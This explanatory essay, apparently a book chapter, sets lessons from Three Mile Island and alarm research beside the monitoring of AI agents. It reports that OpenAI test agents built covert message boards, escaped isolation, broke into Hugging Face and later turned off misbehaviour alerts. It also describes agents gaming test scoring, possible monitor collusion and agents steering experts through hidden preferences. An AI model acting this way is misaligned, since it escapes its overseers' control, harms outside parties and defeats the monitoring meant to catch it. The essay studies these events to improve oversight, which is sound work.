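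When a sensor fails, the display should show its tank in a third state, "unknown", with its own colour. The summary must include that state too. If tank 4's sensor fails and the program leaves the tank out of the count, the display can truthfully report that 99 of 99 tanks are normal. "99 normal, 1 unknown" takes no more room and lets the supervisor know that someone needs to check the tank.

The program can only mark a sensor as unknown if something reveals that it has died. A heartbeat message shows that the equipment is still sending, but a sensor stuck at a normal temperature can keep sending for years. Somebody has to test it with a known input, such as by warming it and checking that the number on the supervisor's screen rises. If a sensor fails without any sign at an average rate of λ times a year, and the site tests it every T years, the sensor is dead for about λT/2 of the time,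 because failures happen on average halfway between tests. If each sensor fails this way once in ten years and is tested yearly, about five of the 100 tanks are unwatched at any moment, and the display shows all five as green. With monthly tests, there are usually no unwatched tanks.

A working sensor can also mislead. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Command and Control* describes a leak through another stuck relief valve at a nuclear plant. The escaping water went into a tank whose level gauge used a float. The leak raised the pressure in the tank from about 20 pounds per square inch to over 260, which pushed the float down, so the gauge reading fell to −9%, below empty, while the tank was filling. The operators took about three hours to realise that the reactor was losing coolant, and then only ten minutes to carry out the steps that stopped the leak. A simple check for impossible values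 would have marked the reading as unreliable and prompted the operators to look for another source of information.

### A summary that closes the question

An accurate status can also mislead by naming a cause before anyone has established it. George Kunder, the duty officer at Three Mile Island, was at home when someone at the plant called to say that the turbine had tripped and the reactor had shut down. This was correct, but it described a routine event and gave no reason to hurry in. When he arrived at about 4:45, he found the pressurizer level above its normal range while the pressure was low, a combination he had never seen.

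The summary should have included the evidence that did not fit. "Reactor shut down; pressure falling while the level rises, cause unknown; relief valve has the signal to close, position not confirmed" is only a little longer. It separates what the crew measured from what they inferred, and a listener who knew about Davis-Besse might have asked about the valve. The crew could also have easily checked whether the valve was open by closing the block valve for a minute and watching the pressure.

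A provisional explanation should come with a time to check it. The operators thought the drain pipe was hot because the valve had opened briefly and the pipe had not yet cooled. That was reasonable ten minutes into the accident, when the pipe would have been hot whether or not the valve had closed. An hour later, the pipe would have been much cooler if the valve had closed, so the same reading was strong evidence of a leak. If somebody had written "pipe should be below 200°F by 4:30" beside the reading, the crew would have had a reason to give up the explanation when the pipe stayed hot.

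### The same wrong picture for everyone

A shared display gives everyone the same information, including the same errors, so agreement among the people using it is little evidence that they are right. At Three Mile Island, supervisors and engineers joined the crew from 4:45 and worked from the same panels, but for more than an hour they reached no better answer. Kaarstad, Mc Donald and Odéen (2024), in *An Explorative Study of Nuclear Operators’ Perception of Groupthink*, asked operators about a related danger, that a crew will settle on one view because nobody wants to disagree.

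People who share an overview display need someone who gets information another way. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required each shift to have a technical advisor, an engineer who watches the plant as a whole and does not operate the controls. Many plants later combined the job with that of a senior operator, which saves a position but makes the advisor less independent of the crew. A technician who checks a tank with a portable thermometer serves the same purpose if he reports his reading before anyone tells him what the screen shows.

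At a shift change, letting the incoming supervisor read the records before hearing from the outgoing crew matters most when nobody can explain how the process is behaving. A supervisor who has already heard the crew's theory may read the records only to confirm it.

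## Automated monitors of AI agents and the people they alert

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that works through a task by itself, running commands, reading files and using websites. The companies that develop these models now run so many agents in their own research that people can review only a tiny share of their work. Automated monitors check the rest and alert staff when something looks wrong.

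In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in May. The account below follows OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and its shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the agents had behaved, but the account of who at OpenAI knew what comes from the company itself.

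### OpenAI, May to July 2026

Some of the agents were in training, and others were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had meant most of them to work separately and without internet access, but agents used an internal service that supplies software packages as a message board to share what they had found, including ways to reach the internet.

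| Date | What happened | Who knew, and what they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents are exchanging messages and reaching the internet | An internal team sees an agent doing both |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and find the message board. On-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop |
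| 4–5 July | The package service fails under the agents' activity, and a second alert follows | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the service. The leaders of the response do not know about the message board |
| 6–7 July | Staff rebuild the service, which wipes the message board. Tests resume | They have closed the security hole that they found |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again | OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July |
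| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. OpenAI contacts it the next day | OpenAI asks as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitor reports unusual use of credentials | Responders start to stop the tests. They see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | They call Hugging Face, and the two companies find that they are probably investigating the same incident |

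Two groups at OpenAI had found the message board before the July response began, but the leaders of the response did not know about it. They saw a compromised server and responded as security teams normally do, by closing the hole, replacing the credentials and rebuilding the server. If they had known that agents were pooling their discoveries, they would have had reason to expect the agents to find another hole. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

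The advice of 27 June is harder to judge. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the responders had a ready explanation for activity that looked like an attack. They were right that the activity came from the test, but that did not establish whether the agents were staying within the test's limits. The message board was evidence that they were not, because these agents were supposed to be working separately. Dekker's warning about hindsight applies here, because the responders were looking at strange behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's two accounts, published the same day, differ on how much to blame them. The technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the companion piece says they "should" have.

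On 17 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had information that the other needed. OpenAI asked whether the break-in had affected its data, but no answer to that question would have revealed that its own agents were responsible. The companies made the link three days later by comparing details that both could check. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigation had turned up OpenAI's server name. Investigators at different organisations can learn more from comparing such details than from asking each other whether anything is wrong.

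The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running their own commands on a Hugging Face machine to gaining administrator-level access across several groups of machines. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests, and in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A team that responds within an hour might have contained either episode. But a team had seen the message board more than six weeks before the break-in, and responding to alerts faster would not have brought that observation to the people who needed it.

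### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI published new rules with its report. They apply to monitors that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes as it goes:

1. The monitor notifies security and research staff, with a goal of 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light.
2. For the most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, it pages staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment.
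3. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time.

No such monitor was running on the July tests. OpenAI has since required one for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. The claim also covers only the alert, which may not be enough to stop a run. On 27 June an alert reached the responders, but the run continued.

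Under the third rule, a run now pauses after an alert unless someone can show that the alert is false. Previously it could continue unless someone saw a reason to stop it. The fourth rule will stop a run if nobody answers the page; in Ohio, the process kept running when a question went unanswered. Bainbridge advised that a system should shut itself down if the process can stop with little loss, which suits a software test much better than an aircraft.

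The drawback is that people will pause many runs unnecessarily. Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitor sends 100 severe pages and 5 of them are real. In half an hour, the responders settle 2 of the real ones and 57 of the 95 false ones.

| | Real alerts (5) | False alerts (95) |
|---|---|---|
| Settled within 30 minutes | 2 | 57 |
| Still in doubt | 3 | 38 |
| Paused, if doubtful runs continue | 2 | 0 |
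| Paused, if doubtful runs stop | 5 | 38 |

Stopping the doubtful runs catches three more real cases but causes 38 needless pauses, or about 13 for each additional case. This is worthwhile if letting a real case continue does at least 13 times as much harm as a needless pause. A break-in at another company does far more harm than a few hours' delay to an experiment, so stopping doubtful runs by default looks right even though most of the pauses are mistakes.

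The tradeoff depends on how many severe alerts there are. According to AI News, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents had produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months by March 2026, and none at the highest level. That is about seven a day for people to review, and no pauses if only the highest level triggers one. The monitors now also cover tests like ExploitGym, in which agents are supposed to behave like attackers, so severe alerts will probably be more common. If false pages became ten times as frequent in the example, there would be about 127 needless pauses for each extra real case, and researchers would begin to press for alerts to be quickly dismissed as false.

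The rule could fail at such decisions because it does not protect against responders who explain away a real alert, as people did with the hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island. If responders wrongly cleared two of the five real cases as false, the default could catch only three. OpenAI therefore needs to define "false" narrowly. Responders have good reason to clear an alert if the agent did not do what was reported, but not if it did it because it was taking a hacking test.

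The company's plan partly covers this. It will list behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and set a response for each level of severity. Such a list works like a ship captain's standing orders. The plan will also specify who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it. These changes address what went wrong in May and June more directly than the half-hour limits do.

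The limits do not cover the whole delay either. The first half-hour begins when the concerning activity is discovered, which may be some time after it happens, and the second begins with the page. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI on an incident in September 2026. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and staff ended the run two and a half hours after that. Nearly 90% of the delay came after the review began. If the alert was one of the severe ones, the new rule called for a decision to pause within half an hour.

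The changes agents make can remain after their run ends. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 parts of the package service that the agents had used for messages. A person who takes over after a pause therefore needs to know what the agents changed and which credentials they hold.

### What government guidance says about an unanswered page

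Organisations that defend computer networks have long had to decide what to do when a responder does not answer. In its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised staff to try the same person again, wait perhaps 15 minutes, and then contact someone more senior. NIST replaced the guide in 2025 with a more general document.

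NIST's procedure is to find another person, while OpenAI's planned procedure is to end the test. The difference makes sense because a company can switch off its own agent but not an outside attacker. The 2012 guide also warned that delaying containment to watch an intruder is dangerous because the intruder may reach other systems. That warning applies even more to agents, which can copy one another's methods within minutes.

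The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American government networks, requires federal agencies to report security incidents within an hour of identifying them. The rule does not apply to OpenAI, a private company. If it had, the hour would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI recognised its agents' connection to Hugging Face, and not in May. In 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA), with CISA and partner agencies, advised organisations that run AI systems to log their inputs and outputs and to automate alerts. That helps with detection, but an organisation still has to choose who receives the alerts and what those people are allowed to stop.

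### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI's customers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on how often people review what its monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50, almost always within a week, and within a few days when a model is new.

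A week is much longer than the 13 hours the Hugging Face intrusion lasted. Besides this review, Anthropic uses other monitors that can block individual actions as they happen, but the agent can still try another action after a block.

People read only about one flagged transcript in 2,000, so the filter between the monitor and the reader largely determines which serious cases they see. Suppose that ten of a week's flags are serious and that the filter includes nine of them in the 50 it passes on (the ten and the nine are invented figures). Readers would find that 18% of what they read was serious, which is high enough to hold their attention, but they would have no sign of the tenth case. If they also read 50 flags chosen at random from the rest each week, they would find such a case about once in 2,000 weeks. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not test the summarising and human review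 extensively.

The queue would also grow quickly in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, reviewers would need nearly two years to read them. They would speed up, though nobody outside the company knows by how much. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a growing delay between a flag and its remedy as a warning that a company's reviewers are overloaded.

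Google DeepMind published a roadmap for controlling its agents in June 2026. Pistillo and colleagues cite it, along with documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as evidence that automated monitors do most of the reviewing and pass suspected problems to people. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a material, unmitigated risk to the public. This aim covers the results of model tests, which may take weeks, and would not alert anyone while an agent was misbehaving.

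According to *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for developers who use its models in their own products, a monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions after the fact and can stop some conversations. When it stops one, the customer's program receives an error, which OpenAI asks developers to show to the person responsible for the task. The customer's staff receive alerts only if someone has subscribed to them for that project. Each alert includes an identification number, which a program must use to fetch the details, and the field for the reason may be empty.

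A customer's alert channel may be quiet because there is no trouble, because nobody subscribed, or because the agent uses an interface that the monitor does not cover. The safest remedy is to assign one person to each project to check the subscription and receive the alerts.

The alert also has a field that shows whether the request is paused. OpenAI warns that a value of "true" means only that the system registered the block, and does not confirm that the agent has stopped. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island had the same defect, but here the guide tells operators to check the task's actual state.

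### People checking an agent's work

Most people who oversee agents are users deciding whether to accept work they asked for, rather than security staff responding to a page. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who did Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code on some tasks, and on others it introduced a defect that the automatic checks either caught or missed. The study recorded participants' on-screen actions, gaze, changes in heart rate and self-reported confidence.

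Participants readily noticed a problem when the checks failed, but they often missed the defect and remained highly confident when the checks passed. Some made only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence and misread it. In Endsley's terms, the first two groups failed to perceive the problem and the last failed to understand it, so showing people more output would help only some of them.

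Earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI suggest how such habits form. One said they stopped examining an agent's work once it was doing a good job. Another said that finding the AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Several did not notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. These are recollections from a small group, but they match what Bainbridge and Norman wrote about automation that hides its difficulties.

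The experiment does not show how often people miss defects in ordinary work. The agent's code was faulty in two of the three conditions, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent nearly always succeeds. They also had less at stake than a programmer whose company will run the code.

An agent can also influence its overseer's decisions. In a study for Anthropic of how agents affect experts' research judgments, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin (2026) gave agents a hidden preference for one option. Pistillo and colleagues report that people then chose that option 86% of the time. Measuring the agents' effect requires knowing how often people would have chosen the option anyway, which would be half the time if there were two equally attractive options. Whatever the size of that effect, a person who learns about the choices only from the agent has no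 independent way to check what it says.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents wear down the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to get a job done while supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and its explanations may not reflect what drove its actions. Many agents ask permission before each step, and users come to grant it out of habit, which researchers call approval fatigue.

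The formula for the share of true alerts explains why permission requests become less effective. If an agent asks before every command, H and F are both 1, so the share of requests that involve harmful commands equals the base rate. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, the overseer will approve 999 harmless requests for each one she should refuse. Asking only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or sending money, would raise that share if the program that decides when to ask classifies actions correctly.

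Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, displays that help people regain their understanding of the situation, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating overseers. Their position paper draws on research into older forms of automation and does not test these remedies. If designers add too many pauses, overseers could stop paying close attention to them, as can happen with permission requests.

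### How many agents one person can oversee

Researchers who study people supervising several robots have a formula for this, which they call fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it back on course. If an agent can run for 30 minutes alone and then needs 3 minutes, its cycle lasts 33 minutes, of which it occupies the overseer for 3. She can therefore look after 33 / 3, or 11, of them. In general,

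systems per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

This assumes that she turns to each agent at the moment it needs her and knows at once what it has been doing. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added the time that a vehicle spends waiting. It may wait while the operator works out its situation, while she finishes with another vehicle, or because she has not noticed that it needs her. Their version is

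systems per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Adding 7 minutes of waiting to the 3 minutes of interaction lowers the answer from 11 to 4 (30 / 10 + 1).

Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to a simulation of one person controlling several drones. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, and the largest cause was operators' loss of situation awareness. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators only handled exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. Overseers who rely on alerts work in much the same way, so alerts are unlikely to remove the limit on how many agents one person can oversee.

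The extended formula gives a cautious planning figure because it treats all waiting time as taking up the overseer's attention. This is correct for the minutes she spends working out what an agent has been doing. It is too strict for the minutes an agent spends in a queue, because she is busy with another agent then and the formula counts those minutes twice. The true limit in the example is between 4 and 11, depending on which kind of waiting is more common.

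Companies' published figures are hard to compare with this. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research staff used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of their own in November 2026, and that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. If each person oversaw 11 agents, 30,000 agents would need about 2,700 people working at once, and if each oversaw 4, they would need 7,500. The formula supports the companies' view that people cannot follow all of this work directly and that monitors have to choose what people see.

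Anthropic has also reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. A drone that waited that long would waste a lot of fuel circling, but an agent that has finished a step and asked a question uses few resources and does no harm while it waits. Delay is dangerous when an agent is doing something wrong and keeps working until a person notices. Fan-out combines both kinds of delay, so it can make a harmless queue look worse than a dangerous one. A company that wants to know whether its people are overseeing too many agents should measure how long they take to stop one.

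The formula also assumes that the machines are independent. OpenAI's agents were passing one another credentials and methods, so 11 of them could become a single problem and all need attention at once. Their neglect time would then be zero.

### Where the older research has not reached

Research on alarms and automation mostly concerns processes that do not respond to being watched. When the engineer at the tank lowers the monitor's threshold, the pump does not change how it fails, so she can estimate the hit rate and rely on it. An AI agent, however, can take its monitor into account. During the July tests, agents speculated in their chain of thought about how the tests were scored and adjusted their work accordingly. If agents can do the same with a monitor, the hit rate a company measures in a trial may not hold for the cases that matter most.

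An AI monitor built on the same model as the agent, or trained on similar data, may miss the same things and so may not be an independent check. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the two may also collude. The earlier arithmetic for two checks that share a faulty sensor applies to AI monitors too, but each company has to measure how much the errors of its own agent and monitor overlap.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a system meant to report their misbehaviour to staff, according to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026).

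Nobody has published a test of the people who receive these alerts. Apollo Research has tested monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI by placing known failures in records of agents' work and counting how many the monitor misses. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, propose testing human reviewers the same way. They have an interest in such tests because Apollo runs them, but similar tests have long been used elsewhere. American airport security adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose correct results only the examiner knows.

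Planted failures would also measure catch rates and response times, which random reading cannot. If a company planted 100 failures in a week's work and 90 reached a person who recognised them, it would know that its monitors, filters and reviewers together catch between about 84% and 96% of failures of that kind. Recording when each reviewer responded would show how long it takes for a severe alert to lead to a pause. Repeating the test during a surge of false alerts would show whether responders begin to dismiss alerts without investigating, as the research on probability matching suggests they might.

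Pistillo and colleagues concede that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers do on ordinary days, because reviewers who suspect a test look harder. A company could reduce the problem by planting failures continually, at a low rate and without notice, so that reviewers couldn't tell test days from ordinary ones. But at Anthropic's rate of 50 transcripts a week, five planted failures would take up a tenth of the reviewers' time.
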